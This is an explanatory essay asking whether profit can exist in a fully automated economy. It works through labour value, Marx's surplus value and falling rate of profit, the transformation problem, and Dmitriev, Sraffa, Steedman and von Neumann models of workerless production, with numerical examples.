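# Can profit exist without human labour? Labour value, rent and the automated economy

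## What the question asks and the terms it needs

The labour theory of value is a family of theories that explain the exchange value of goods by the labour needed to produce them. Adam Smith and David Ricardo gave it its classical form between 1776 and 1817. Karl Marx later used it to explain profit as well as price, and held that everyone who lives from owning capital or land lives from work that employers do not pay for. Machines have always been an awkward case for this view, and an economy that runs on machines alone is the extreme case. If the owners of robots, farmland or copper deposits could still earn an income when nobody worked, the claim that all profit comes from labour would be false, or true only of economies that employ people. Part of the dispute is about economics, but a good deal of it comes from people using "profit" and "value" in different senses.

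### A firm with no workers

Suppose a firm makes industrial robots. Robots build the new robots, run the plant and repair it, and the plant stands on land the firm owns. A plant of the Japanese robot maker Fanuc comes fairly close. According to Manufacturing Dive, it reportedly runs for a month with little human input and makes 50 robots per 24-hour shift. Most "dark" factories depend more on people, who still come in for maintenance, set-up, audits and exceptions, according to Hannover Messe's *The last one turns off the lights*.

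In a year the imaginary firm makes robots worth €10 million. It pays other firms €5 million for steel, chips and electricity, and keeps robots worth €1 million to replace the ones that wore out. It pays no wages. The question is where the remaining €4 million comes from.

The owner would probably call all of it profit. Smith thought this a common confusion. In *Of the Component Parts of the Price of Commodities*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he described a gentleman who farms part of his own estate and calls his whole gain profit, although some of it is the rent a tenant would have paid him. The robot firm also owns its site, so if another firm would pay €1 million a year to use it, €1 million of the income is rent, meaning payment to the owner of a scarce asset for its use, beyond any cost of producing the asset. The other €3 million is profit, which is what remains of the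 sales after subtracting used-up inputs, wages and rent. If the firm advanced €20 million for machines and stocks, its rate of profit is 15 per cent. Interest is the part of profit that a borrower pays to a lender. If the firm had borrowed half its capital at 5 per cent, €500,000 of the €3 million would go to the bank, without any change in production.

In *Value, Price and Profit*, an address of 1865, Marx used "profit" more widely, to include rent and interest. On this definition, if a scarce site can earn rent when nobody works, an economy without workers has profit whatever the return on machines. The narrow definition is needed for the harder question of whether machines that other machines can copy would still earn more than it costs to replace them.

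Full automation means that no human works at any stage of production, including making and repairing the machines. The robot firm does not meet this standard, since people may have mined the ore in its steel or run the power station. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats full automation as a limit that an economy approaches as the tasks that need humans disappear. This seems right, given how far even the most automated factories are from full automation.

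### Labour content

The price of a good is the money a buyer pays for one unit of it. Its labour content is the hours of work needed to make that unit, including the work needed to make all the produced inputs. Marx called this the good's value. The mathematician Moshé Machover (2023), in *L-content and price*, avoids the word "value" because it has too many other meanings.

A one-good economy is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that growing one unit of corn uses up half a unit of corn as seed and takes one hour of work. Call the labour content of a unit x. The seed brings half of x with it and the farmer adds an hour, so

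x = 0.5x + 1

and x = 2. A unit of corn contains two hours of labour, although the farmer spent only one hour on it. The other hour is in the seed. Counting backwards gives the same answer: an hour this season, half an hour last season to grow the seed, a quarter of an hour to grow the seed of that seed, and so on, which adds up to two. The hour from this season is living labour. The rest is past labour.

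With many goods the rule is the same. The labour content of a good equals the labour content of the inputs that one unit uses up, plus the hours of direct work. Let v be the list of labour contents, ℓ the list of direct hours per unit, and A a table in which each column shows the inputs that one unit of a good uses up. Then

v = vA + ℓ, and so v = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹ = ℓ + ℓA + ℓA² + …

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number one. The sum settles at a finite figure only if the economy can reproduce itself. Corn that needs half a unit of seed per unit passes this test, and corn that needed 1.2 units would not.

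Zachariah and Cockshott (2020), in *Classical labour values*, apply the formula to an economy that produces iron, corn and sugar. A unit of iron takes 0.6 weeks of work and no produced inputs, so its labour content is 0.6. A unit of corn takes 0.2 weeks of direct work, but it also uses 0.2 units of iron and a little corn, so its labour content is 0.33. Sugar's is 0.51. Suppose that at the end of the period the economy has 10 units of iron, 100 of corn and 50 of sugar left after replacing everything used up in production. This bundle is its physical surplus, and it took about 64 weeks of work. If a week's work earns one unit of corn, the workers eat about 64 of the 100 units, and the remaining corn, the iron and the sugar go to investment or to other people. Zachariah and Cockshott call only this smaller bundle the "surplus product". In an economy without workers, the two bundles would be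 the same.

In the formula, full automation means that every direct labour hour is zero. For corn the equation becomes x = 0.5x, whose only solution is x = 0. Each harvest still yields twice the seed that went into it. Full automation therefore reduces labour content to zero but leaves the physical surplus unchanged, and much of the argument is about which of these two quantities profit depends on. Machover lists virgin land, untapped minerals, patents and copyrights as things that people already buy and sell at a price despite their having no labour content.

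### From Smith to Marx

Smith began with a society of hunters, where if killing a beaver usually takes twice the labour of killing a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. But he confined this rule to the time before anyone had accumulated capital or fenced off land. After that, owners of capital and landlords want a share, and Smith made wages, profit and rent the three original sources of all exchangeable value. He also saw that profit is not proportional to the number of workers. If two workshops each spend £300 a year on wages, but one uses materials worth £700 and the other £7,000, then at a 10 per cent rate of profit their owners expect about £100 and £730.

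Ricardo thought Smith had given up the rule too early. Hunters need weapons, which take labour to make, so in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) he counted that labour too. The value of a pair of stockings reflects the work of the cotton grower, the sailor, the spinner and weaver, and a portion of the work of whoever built the ship and the machines. He excluded rare statues, old coins and wines from one small patch of soil, because no amount of labour can produce more of them. He also conceded that goods that tie up capital for longer must pay profit on that capital, so in his example two goods that take the same labour in a year sell for £5,500 and £6,050. Changes in wages can therefore shift relative prices, though he estimated by no more than 6 or 7 per cent.

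Marx adopted the labour measure and used it to explain profit. In his account, workers perform more labour than it takes to produce the goods their wages buy, and the difference is surplus value. In a letter to Engels in January 1868, he listed first among the new elements of *Capital* that it dealt with surplus value in general before dividing it into rent, profit and interest. Smith builds a price up from wages, profit and rent, so for him an owner's income is a source of value in its own right. Marx instead starts from a total of labour and divides it into shares, which together cannot exceed that total. Heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* concludes that, if Marx is right, capitalism must have ceased to exist by the time production is purely mechanical.

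### One firm, one industry, the whole economy

People who disagree about workerless profit are often talking about different scales. They may mean a single firm run by robots, an industry without workers while other industries still employ them, or an economy in which nobody works.

Socialist Standard's *Lights Out* explains that, in Marx's theory, a single factory without workers can be profitable but a whole economy without them cannot. Marx divided capital into constant capital, spent on machines and materials, and variable capital, spent on wages. Suppose one industry has 60 of constant and 40 of variable capital, and another has 90 and 10. If workers produce surplus value equal to their wages, the two industries produce 50 of surplus value on a total capital of 200. Competition moves capital between them until both earn the same rate of profit, 25 per cent. If a factory without workers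 then joins them, with 100 of capital all in machines, it adds no surplus value. The same 50 is now shared across 300 of capital, so all three earn 16.7 per cent. If the other two industries also had no workers, there would be no surplus value to share and therefore no profit.

*Robots and Capitalism*, by the economist Ian Steedman, reaches the same result for a single industry without using surplus value. Its model economy makes software, hardware and a consumer good, and only the software industry employs anyone. When wages take half of the net product, all three industries earn a profit rate of 13.3 per cent. Marxists and their critics therefore largely agree that a single firm or industry can profit without workers. They disagree about what happens when the software industry has no workers either. On Marx's reasoning the rate of profit should fall to zero, but in Steedman's equations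 it rises.

Demand is another reason why a single firm is a poor guide to a whole economy. John Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, quotes *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper in which each firm that automates keeps all of its cost savings but bears only a fraction of the fall in spending that its layoffs cause. The robot firm can sell to people whom other firms pay, but a whole economy has no other economy to sell to. This does not rule out profit in a workerless economy, but it means we cannot judge this from the Fanuc plant.

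### Four claims

"Profit comes from labour" can mean at least four things:

1. A positive rate of profit requires labour.
2. Labour is the source of profit.
3. Prices follow labour time.
4. Profit needs wage-earners to buy the output.

Labour might be necessary for profit without being its source, so an argument that it is the source has to show more than necessity. *The Struggle with Inequality* (2021) accepts that, in the standard case, profit is positive exactly when surplus value is. But it points out that one can calculate the "embodied wheat" or "embodied gasoline" in goods just as one can the embodied labour. If every process needs electricity, there is no profit without electricity either, but few people conclude that electricity is the source of profit.

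Labour might also be the source of profit even if prices are not proportional to labour time, as Machover holds. He defends Marx's account of exploitation but sees no good reason to believe that prices were ever strictly proportional to labour content. He looks instead for a link that holds on average. In his example, workers who add 4,000 hours of labour to a firm's materials add €240,000 to the price of those materials, so the price rate (price divided by labour content) is €60 per hour. Strict proportionality would require the same €60 rate for every good in the economy.

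Proportional prices would not settle where profit comes from either. In Ricardo's example, the owners of the hunters' weapons could take a half, a fourth or an eighth of the catch without changing the exchange rate between beaver and deer, so a rule about relative prices does not explain why the owners get anything.

The claim about wage-earners as buyers concerns selling and does not require a labour theory of value. Branko Milanovic, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, gives two reasons to think that a wholly automated economy would have a rate of profit near zero. The Marxian reason is that it produces no surplus value, and the neoclassical reason is that nobody has the wages to buy its output. On LessWrong, cousin_it (2026), in *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, rejects the argument from demand because firms can buy from one another, but this objection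 does not affect the argument from surplus value.

The four claims are not wholly independent, though. If labour is the source of all profit, then profit requires labour. If profit needs wage-earners as buyers, it also requires labour, since wage-earners work. A single sound example of a workerless economy with a positive rate of profit would therefore refute three of the claims, if they are meant without exception. It would not refute the claim that prices follow labour time wherever people do work, or the more modest claim that labour is the source of profit in economies like the present one. Milanovic allows that massive redistribution to people who do not work could keep demand up. On that view, profit needs buyers with money, who need not be wage-earners.

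## Marx's argument that only living labour yields profit

Marx set out to explain how a manufacturer can pay full price for materials, machines and work, sell the product, and end up with more money than he started with. To rule out cheating as the explanation, Marx assumed in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that goods sell in proportion to their labour content, so that nobody gains by buying cheap or selling dear. The gain must then arise while the manufacturer uses what he bought. Marx argued that only labour power, the capacity to work that workers hire out by the day or the week, adds more value to the product than it costs.

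### Machines, workers and the working day

In Marx's view, machines and materials cannot add more value to a product than they cost. If a machine costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days, £1 of its value passes into each day's product, and by the end the owner has recovered only the £1,000. This holds however useful the machine is, because its value depends on the work of making it and not on what it does afterwards. Marx argued that wind, water and ore still in the ground help to produce things but add no value, since nobody made them. He called money spent on machines and materials constant capital because its value does not change in production.

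The formula for labour content gives the same result, since it counts every input at exactly its own labour content. Suppose a robot that took 500 days of labour to make builds ten copies of itself, without human help, before it wears out. Each copy therefore has a labour content of 50 days. The owner has ten robots instead of one, but on Marx's accounting nobody has added any value.

Workers are different because the cost of keeping a worker for a day is separate from the amount of work they can do in that day. For Marx, the value of labour power equals the labour required to produce the goods a worker needs to live, including the cost of training and of raising children. He allowed that custom and history affect what counts as a need. In his example, a day's supply of these goods takes six hours of labour to produce. Six hours of labour correspond to three shillings, so the daily wage is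 three shillings.

But the employer has bought the whole day, and can make the worker spin cotton for twelve hours instead of six. Marx compared the two cases (s. stands for shillings):

| | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 10s. | 20s. |
| Wear of spindles | 2s. | 4s. |
| Wage | 3s. | 3s. |
| Total cost | 15s. | 27s. |
| Price of the yarn | 15s. | 30s. |
| Surplus value | 0 | 3s. |

Cotton and spindles cost twice as much in the longer day and add twice as much to the price of the yarn, so they make no difference to the gain. Only the wage stays the same while what it buys adds twice as much. Marx therefore called money spent on wages variable capital. The rate of surplus value, which is surplus value divided by wages, is 3/3, or 100 per cent. The rate of profit is 3/27, or about 11 per cent, because the owner also advanced money for the cotton and spindles.

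Marx's imaginary manufacturer protests that he deserves something for not spending his 15 shillings on himself. Marx answers that there is nothing to reward him with, since the yarn made in a six-hour day is worth only what went into it. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because it works only for readers who already accept that labour determines value. Someone who thinks profit is a payment for waiting would also deny that yarn sells at its labour content, just as Ricardo denied it for goods that tie up capital for longer.

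### How a firm without workers earns a profit

In Socialist Standard's example, a factory without workers shares in surplus value produced elsewhere, because competition equalises rates of profit. Marx explained how this happens in the third volume of *Capital*. Owners move their capital out of heavily mechanised industries, which would earn very little if goods sold at prices matching their labour content. Supply there falls and prices rise. In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, five industries that would otherwise earn between 5 and 40 per cent all end up with the average of 22 per cent. Their goods then sell at the price of production, which covers costs and adds the average rate of profit on the capital advanced.

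Marx compared capitalists to stockholders in one company, because each draws profit in proportion to the capital he invests rather than the surplus value his own workers produce. He wrote in *Capital Vol. III Part II* that even a capitalist who employed no workers "would derive his profit quite as much from unpaid surplus-labour" as one who spent all his capital on wages.

Suppose that an economy has a fully automated sector beside a sector that employs people, and that workers again produce surplus value equal to their wages (figures in millions of euros):

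| Sector | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value produced | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 900 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Human | 100 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Whole economy | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The common rate of profit is 500/1,500, or 33.3 per cent. The automated sector has three-fifths of the capital, so it receives 300 of the 500 in profit, although it produced none of it. The transfer happens through prices, because the automated sector's output has a labour content worth 900 and sells for 1,200, while the human sector's output has a labour content worth 1,100 and sells for 800. On this account, high profits at a firm with almost no workers are not evidence against Marx.

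The result depends on capital moving freely between the sectors. In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx claimed that railways, which had very high constant capital for their time, earned only interest rather than the average profit. If the owners of the automated sector accepted a return of 10 per cent, they would receive 90 and leave 410 for the human sector, whose rate of profit would be 68 per cent.

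Landlords draw on the same 500. *Capital Vol. III Part VII* states that average profit and rent together can never exceed total surplus value. Marx applied this limit even to monopoly rents, which he thought must come out of either wages or the surplus value in other goods. A copper mine without miners could therefore pay its owner in this economy, but only at the expense of other owners or workers.

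### The falling rate of profit

If the human sector shrinks to a tenth of its size, with 10 of constant capital, 50 of wages and 50 of surplus value, and the automated sector grows to 1,440, total capital is still 1,500. But there is only 50 of surplus value to share, so the rate of profit falls to 3.3 per cent. The automated sector receives 48 of the 50. With no workers left, surplus value would be zero.

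Marx thought that capitalism was already moving in this direction. *Capital Vol. III* gives a series of examples in which wages and surplus value both stay at 100 while constant capital rises from 50 to 400, and the rate of profit falls from 66.7 to 20 per cent. Lower wages could slow this fall, but only up to a point. Two workers who worked 12 hours a day and needed no wages would provide 24 hours of surplus labour, half as much as 24 workers who each provided two hours.

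Total profit can still grow while the rate falls. In another of Marx's examples, wages and surplus value each rise from 2 million to 3 million while constant capital rises from 4 million to 15 million. Profit grows by 50 per cent, but the rate halves from 33.3 to 16.7 per cent. Total profit can grow in this way only if employment keeps growing. Marx thought that capitalism required a growing number of wage-workers, and that an absolute fall in their number "would cause a revolution".

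Marx argued that owners automate, even though this eventually lowers their profits, because the first firm with a cheaper method sells at the old price and earns an extra profit. Its competitors then have to copy the method, the price falls, and every firm is left with more constant capital per worker. He also gave a reason why owners might stop short. Suppose that a product costs half a shilling in machine wear, 17½ in materials and 2 in wages, and that workers add another 2 of surplus value. A new machine halves the labour but trebles the wear. Because the owner pays for only half of the labour, the machine saves 2 shillings' worth of labour but only 1 shilling in wages. The extra wear cancels that saving, so the cost stays at 20 shillings and the owner has no reason to install the machine.

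*What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) draws a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence (AI). Displaced workers become cheap to hire, which makes costly robots less attractive, so on Marx's reasoning mass technological unemployment is unlikely as long as capitalism lasts. This suggests that Marx did not expect capitalism to reach full automation, and that the prediction of zero profit describes what would happen if it did.

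The prediction also depends on the value of the machines. The rate fell to 3.3 per cent because the automated sector had 1,440 of constant capital. But if machines build the machines, their labour content falls too. If constant capital had fallen to 90, total capital would have been 150, and the surplus value of 50 would again have given a rate of 33.3 per cent. Marx knew that cheaper machines raise the rate of profit, and he counted such effects among the reasons why the fall is only a tendency. Under full automation, surplus value and the labour content of capital are both zero. The rate of profit is then zero divided by zero, which has no definite value, so labour accounting alone cannot determine what the owners of such an economy would earn.

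Many Marxists reject the law of the falling rate of profit even for economies with workers. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, and real wages do not change, the new common rate of profit cannot be lower than the old one. Defenders of Marx reply that the proof compares states in which prices have settled, and that prices may never settle. Reading Capital's *The Law Itself* lists the German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich among those who reject the law, and cites others who answered him.

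### Milanovic's second sector

Milanovic accepts the prediction for a wholly automated economy but does not think AI will produce one. He argues this in the essay on the future of capitalism that Jacobin reprinted in 2026 as *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*. Early twentieth-century Marxists such as Rosa Luxemburg and Henryk Grossman expected automation to reduce profits for capitalists as a class. Milanovic notes that people now expect AI to raise profits, and asks whether Marx's theory can explain this.

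His answer is that automation in one part of the economy increases demand for things that people do better, or that buyers prefer a person to do, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking and very good teaching. This second sector would spend a lot on wages relative to machines and so would produce a lot of surplus value. Competition between capitals would share out this surplus value, and the AI sector would earn profits in proportion to its very large capital. The average rate of profit could even rise.

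In the two-sector economy, a human sector with wages of 500 can support 4,400 of automated capital at a 10 per cent rate of profit. If the automated capital doubles, the human sector must double too, or the rate of profit falls. Milanovic's argument therefore implies that AI profits stay high only if labour-intensive work keeps growing alongside them. He gives plausible examples of such work but does not estimate how much it is likely to grow. One reader who replied to the essay pointed out that the taste for human work formed when all work was human. People who grow up with AI-made music and writing may care less about who made them.

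### The passage on machines

Before *Capital*, Marx had written about the end point of automation in a passage of his 1857–58 notebooks, the *Grundrisse*, now known as *The Fragment on Machines*. He argued that, as industry develops, wealth depends less on hours worked and more on science and its application to production. The worker stands beside the production process as its "watchman and regulator". Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer be its measure, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". In Marx's account, capital causes this breakdown itself, because it reduces labour time as far as it can while still measuring wealth by labour time. He expected the result to be free time for everyone.

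This prediction differs from a falling rate of profit. If labour time stops measuring wealth, the labour theory no longer applies to a fully automated economy. The theory then does not imply that the owners of such an economy earn nothing, and such an economy could not refute it. But the passage does not explain why the owners of the machines would give them up. Vienneau (2024), in *Is The Labor Theory Of Value Compatible With Automation?*, similarly finds it unclear what part the working class plays in this ending, and asks whether the story is consistent with *Capital*.

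Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, argues that Marx was writing in 1857 in expectation of a great crisis and had not yet worked out several of his main concepts. He lacked a clear concept of constant capital and an adequate account of relative surplus value, the surplus value employers gain when higher productivity makes workers' consumption goods cheaper. With these concepts in place, machines are a normal way of increasing surplus value, not a sign of breakdown. On Heinrich's reading, Marx silently corrects the 1857 notebooks in the first volume of *Capital*. That seems right as an account of how Marx's thinking changed, but it does not explain what happens when there are no workers left whose consumption goods could become cheaper.

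### The transformation problem

Marx's explanation of how a workerless firm earns profit relies on converting labour contents into prices of production. Critics have attacked this step since the 1890s, and the difficulty of carrying it out consistently is known as the transformation problem. Marx computed each industry's costs from the labour content of its inputs, but firms buy their inputs at prices of production too. He warned in *Capital Vol. III Part II* that treating the labour content of inputs as equal to their price can lead to error, but said his analysis did not require a closer look.

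In 1907 the economist and statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz argued that Marx's method is inconsistent. He considered an economy that reproduces itself each year without growing, in which one industry makes all the means of production, another makes everything workers consume, and a third makes luxuries for the owners.

| Industry | Constant capital | Wages | Surplus value | Labour content | Marx's price | Consistent price |
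|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of production | 225 | 90 | 60 | 375 | 408.3 | 420 |
| Wage goods | 100 | 120 | 80 | 300 | 285.2 | 280 |
| Luxuries | 50 | 90 | 60 | 200 | 181.5 | 175 |
| Total | 375 | 300 | 200 | 875 | 875 | 875 |

Marx's method gives a rate of profit of 200/675, or 29.6 per cent, and adds profit at that rate to each industry's costs. The makers of machines and materials then sell their output for 408.3. But according to the constant capital column, the three industries that buy this output paid 375 for it. Each sale is also a purchase, so the two figures cannot both be right.

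The remedy is to solve for the prices of inputs and outputs together, which gives the figures in the last column and a rate of profit of 25 per cent. Marx held that total price equals total labour content and that total profit equals total surplus value. In the consistent solution, total price is 875, which equals total labour content, but total profit is 175 instead of 200. Rescaling all prices so that profit comes to 200 raises the total price to 1,000. In general, prices can be scaled to satisfy either equality but not both.

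The more important consequence for automation is that the 25 per cent depends only on the industries that make means of production and wage goods. If the luxury industry replaced all its workers with machines, total surplus value would fall, but the rate of profit would stay at 25 per cent as long as production methods and real wages in the other two industries did not change. So profits do not simply come out of a common pool to which every worker contributes. This is awkward for Milanovic's argument, because if only owners pay for the ice-skaters and fine cooks, the surplus labour in those trades does nothing to sustain the rate of profit in the AI sector.

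One defence of Marx, made by Anwar Shaikh in the 1970s, is that his calculation is the first step of a longer one. Repeating the calculation with the new prices fed back into the costs converges on the consistent prices. In the example, the price of the means of production rises from 375 to 408.3 and eventually to 420. This corrects the procedure, but total price and total profit still do not both match total value and total surplus value.

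Gérard Duménil and Duncan Foley, working separately around 1980, compared the year's net output with only the new labour performed that year. In the example, people work 500 hours and the net output sells for 455, so an hour corresponds to 0.91 in money. The profit of 175 then represents 192 hours, and the wages of 280 represent the other 308. Profit always equals surplus labour on this approach, but only by definition, because the approach measures the value of labour power by the money wage and not by the labour content of what workers buy. So it gives people who doubt that labour is the source of profit no reason to change their minds.

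Andrew Kliman and Alan Freeman deny that Marx made an error. They argue that firms buy inputs before they sell outputs, so the means of production can cost 375 this year and sell for 408.3 afterwards, and both of Marx's equalities hold. Their reading removes the contradiction, but critics point out that if prices stay the same from year to year, the rate of profit equals Bortkiewicz's and calculating labour contents does not affect it.

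Steedman pressed this last point in *Marx after Sraffa* (1977). One can calculate the 25 per cent from the physical inputs and outputs of each industry and the goods that workers' wages buy, without first calculating labour contents. The same equations can be solved for an economy whose wage bill is zero.

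## Profit in an economy without workers

In an 1898 essay on Ricardo's theory of value, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including more machines, and argued that their owners could still earn a profit. This departed from his usual method. As Mori (2010) explains in *Charasoff and Dmitriev*, Dmitriev normally assumed that the production of any good could be traced back, through the tools used and the tools that made them, to something workers made without tools. He could then calculate the price by adding up the wages at every stage, with profit on each. If nobody works, there are no wages, and this method gives a price of zero for everything.

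### Machines that make machines

Machines that make machines need a different calculation, because the chain has no first stage. This year's machine was made using one of last year's, which was made using one from the year before. Piero Sraffa, the Cambridge economist whose *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960) revived the classical theory of prices, thought that all production was circular in this sense. *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz* (Gehrke and Kurz, 2006) draws on Sraffa's unpublished notes to explain that, as a result, the rate of profit would have a finite maximum even if wages fell to zero. Sraffa also helped to rescue Dmitriev from obscurity. According to Fonseca's *Vladimir Karpovich Dmitriev*, Dmitriev is now considered the first "Neo-Ricardian", a name for economists who, like Steedman, derive prices from physical inputs and outputs.

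*Sraffa/von neumann and falling rate of profit* (Bhandari, 2002), a post to an email list on political economy, sets out the economist Spencer Pack's numerical example of Dmitriev's idea. In the example, computers are the only input and wear out in one period. A unit of gold costs $1 by definition.

| Industry | Computers used | Output | Price per unit | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 28 | 56 computers | $1.50 | $42 | $42 |
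| Gold | 16 | 48 units | $1.00 | $24 | $24 |
| Wheat | 12 | 8 units | $4.50 | $18 | $18 |

The computer industry alone determines the rate of profit. It turns 28 computers into 56, so it earns 100 per cent whatever a computer costs. The other two industries must earn the same rate, which fixes the price of a computer at $1.50 and wheat at $4.50. After the owners replace the 56 worn-out computers, they have the gold and the wheat left, which sell for $84, equal to the total profit.

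Competition would not remove this profit, even though any owner of a computer can make copies. If a price war pushed computers down to $1.20, computer makers would still earn 100 per cent, because the computers they use up would be cheaper too. Gold producers, however, would earn 150 per cent. Owners would therefore move computers into gold, fewer new computers would be made, and their price would rise again. So machines that other machines can copy earn more than it costs to replace them, at least as long as nothing else they need, such as land, runs short.

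### Steedman's reply to Morris-Suzuki

In the 1980s the historian Tessa Morris-Suzuki used Japanese data to argue that economies run by robots were already starting to appear. Like Marx, she held that profit comes from surplus value. Once robots run the factories, she argued, owners can get surplus value only from the people who design new software and fit it to the machines, so total profit would eventually fall if that work stopped. She thought software work could support profits only for a time, because firms would probably automate it as well.

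Steedman answered her in 1985 with the model economy of software, hardware and a consumer good. The software and hardware wear out in one period, and owners pay wages at the end of that period.

| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labour used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | L | 5 |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Consumer good | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The three industries together use up 5 units of software and 8 of hardware, which is just what they produce. One unit of the consumer good is left as net output. Let s and h be the prices of software and hardware, measured in units of the consumer good, w the wage and r the rate of profit. Each industry's sales must cover its capital, profit on that capital and any wages:

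(s + h)(1 + r) + wL = 5s

(3s + 5h)(1 + r) = 8h

(s + 2h)(1 + r) = 1

With L = 1, one unit of labour produces one unit of net output, so the consumer good has a labour content of 1. A wage of 0.5 gives workers half of the net output, leaving a surplus value of 0.5. The equations then give a rate of profit of 13.3 per cent, with s = 0.226 and h = 0.328.

With L = 0, surplus value is zero. The wage term disappears, and the first two equations contain only the rate of profit and the ratio of the two prices. Writing R for 1 + r, the software equation makes h/s equal to (5 − R)/R, and the hardware equation makes it equal to 3R/(8 − 5R). Setting these equal gives

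2R² − 33R + 40 = 0

The only solution with positive prices is R = 1.317, a rate of profit of 31.7 per cent. The third equation then gives s = 0.115 and h = 0.322. The result, with rounded figures, is as follows:

| Industry | Capital advanced | Profit | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.437 | 0.139 | 0.576 |
| Hardware | 1.955 | 0.620 | 2.576 |
| Consumer good | 0.759 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| Total | 3.152 | 1.000 | 4.152 |

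Total profit is 1, enough to buy the whole net output. The rate of profit more than doubles because owners now receive all of the net output instead of half, and because their capital costs 3.15 instead of 3.75, since software is cheaper without wages. Labour enters the equations only through the total wage bill, wL, so the rate would be the same if the economy had unpaid workers. For these methods of production, Sraffa's finite maximum rate of profit is 31.7 per cent.

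Nothing abrupt happens when the last worker leaves. Suppose that software production needs only a tenth of the labour and that the wage per unit of labour is still 0.5:

| Labour used | Surplus value | Total profit | Rate of profit | Surplus value ÷ labour content of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 29.6% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 31.7% | 0 ÷ 0 |

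The rate of profit rises as surplus value shrinks towards zero. Even the rate in Marx's labour accounts rises, because the labour content of the machines falls faster than surplus value. That rate approaches 23.1 per cent as labour approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. This result damages Morris-Suzuki's prediction more than the case with no workers does, because it concerns an economy that still has some.

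The example favours automation because the software workers disappear and nothing replaces them. If the software industry instead needs two units of hardware without workers, where it needed one before, the rate of profit is 17.1 per cent. If it needs four, the rate is zero, but firms would not choose the four-unit method while they could hire workers at a wage of 0.5. At the old prices, replacing the worker pays only if it takes less than about 1.34 extra units of hardware, and in that range the new rate of profit is above 13.3 per cent, which agrees with Okishio's theorem.

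### A physical surplus and someone to claim it

With four units of hardware, the workerless economy makes no profit because it can only replace what it uses up. In the corn economy described earlier, a unit of corn takes half a unit of seed. Without labour, the price equation is p = (1 + r) × 0.5p, so the rate of profit is 100 per cent. If a unit of corn took 1.2 units of seed, the rate would be negative. With many goods, the rate of profit is positive if the economy can produce more of its inputs than it uses up.

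The price equations are p = (1 + r)pA, where p is the list of prices and A is the table of inputs. In 1910 the Russian mathematician Georg von Charasoff solved such equations by repeated calculation, using the costs from one round as the prices for the next. Shaikh later used the same kind of calculation to defend Marx. Mori shows that, under fairly mild conditions, relative prices settle at the same values whatever the starting prices. In Steedman's workerless economy, if software and hardware both start at a price of 1, hardware costs 2.5 times as much as software after one round, 2.77 times after two and 2.79 times after three, and the ratio settles at 2.80.

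How a surplus is divided between industries depends on prices. Kurz and Salvadori, in *'Classical' Roots of Input-Output Analysis*, describe an example that the French engineer Achille-Nicolas Isnard published in 1781. Wheat growers use 10 quarters of wheat and 10 tonnes of iron to produce 40 quarters of wheat, while iron makers use 5 quarters of wheat and 10 tonnes of iron to produce 60 tonnes of iron. Isnard's inputs included food for workers, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were fuel and spare parts. Together the two industries produce a surplus of 25 quarters of wheat and 40 tonnes of iron. If a quarter of wheat sells for a third of a tonne of iron, the wheat growers only recover their costs and the iron makers get the whole surplus. If it sells for 10 tonnes, the wheat growers get the whole surplus. Owners who can move their capital between the industries will push the price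 to about 2.3 tonnes, where both industries earn the same rate of profit.

Profit also depends on ownership. If Steedman's robots belonged to the public, the unit of consumer good would still exist, but the government might hand it out as a dividend and nobody would call it profit. A positive rate of profit therefore needs a physical surplus and private owners who can keep others from taking it. It needs labour only if labour is necessary to produce the surplus.

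### Von Neumann's growing economy

The owners in Steedman's example consume the whole surplus, so their economy never grows. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the opposite case in a paper published in English in 1945. In his model, owners reinvest the whole surplus and every good grows at the same rate, g. The output of each good is then 1 + g times the amount used up, so at any prices total sales are 1 + g times total costs. If every industry earns a rate of profit r, total sales are also 1 + r times total costs. The rate of profit therefore equals the rate of growth.

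Steedman's figures illustrate this. Suppose the owners make no consumer goods and start with 100 units of software and 149 of hardware. If they use about 26.3 of each to make software and the rest to make hardware, they end the period with about 132 units of software and 196 of hardware, an increase of 31.7 per cent in each. If the owners reinvested only half of their profit, the economy would grow by 15.9 per cent a period at the same rate of profit.

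The equality was not entirely new. Kurz and Salvadori find it in an 1821 example by the economist Robert Torrens, and Mori finds it in Charasoff's book. Torrens and Charasoff still had workers in their economies. Von Neumann treated labour as a product, made from the food and clothing that workers consume. Renaud and Cockshott (2016), in *Humans, Robots and Values*, point out that robots can therefore replace the workers without any change to the mathematics. Firms would buy from one another and earn profits, and all their output would go into more machines until the economy reached the physical limits of the Earth. Renaud and Cockshott consider this capitalism reduced to absurdity, because it serves no human consumers. They add a version without growth, in which the robots make luxuries for their owners. Steedman's workerless economy is of this type.

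Their conclusion is notable because they defend the labour theory of value for economies that employ people. They think the theory holds because only human labour can do almost any job, and that it would stop holding if robots could too. They expect robots to lower the rate of profit as long as every industry still needs some labour, and they cite Japan's low return on capital. This is weak evidence, since Japan also had an ageing population and a long slump. But by their argument, profits could fall during automation and still be positive once it is complete.

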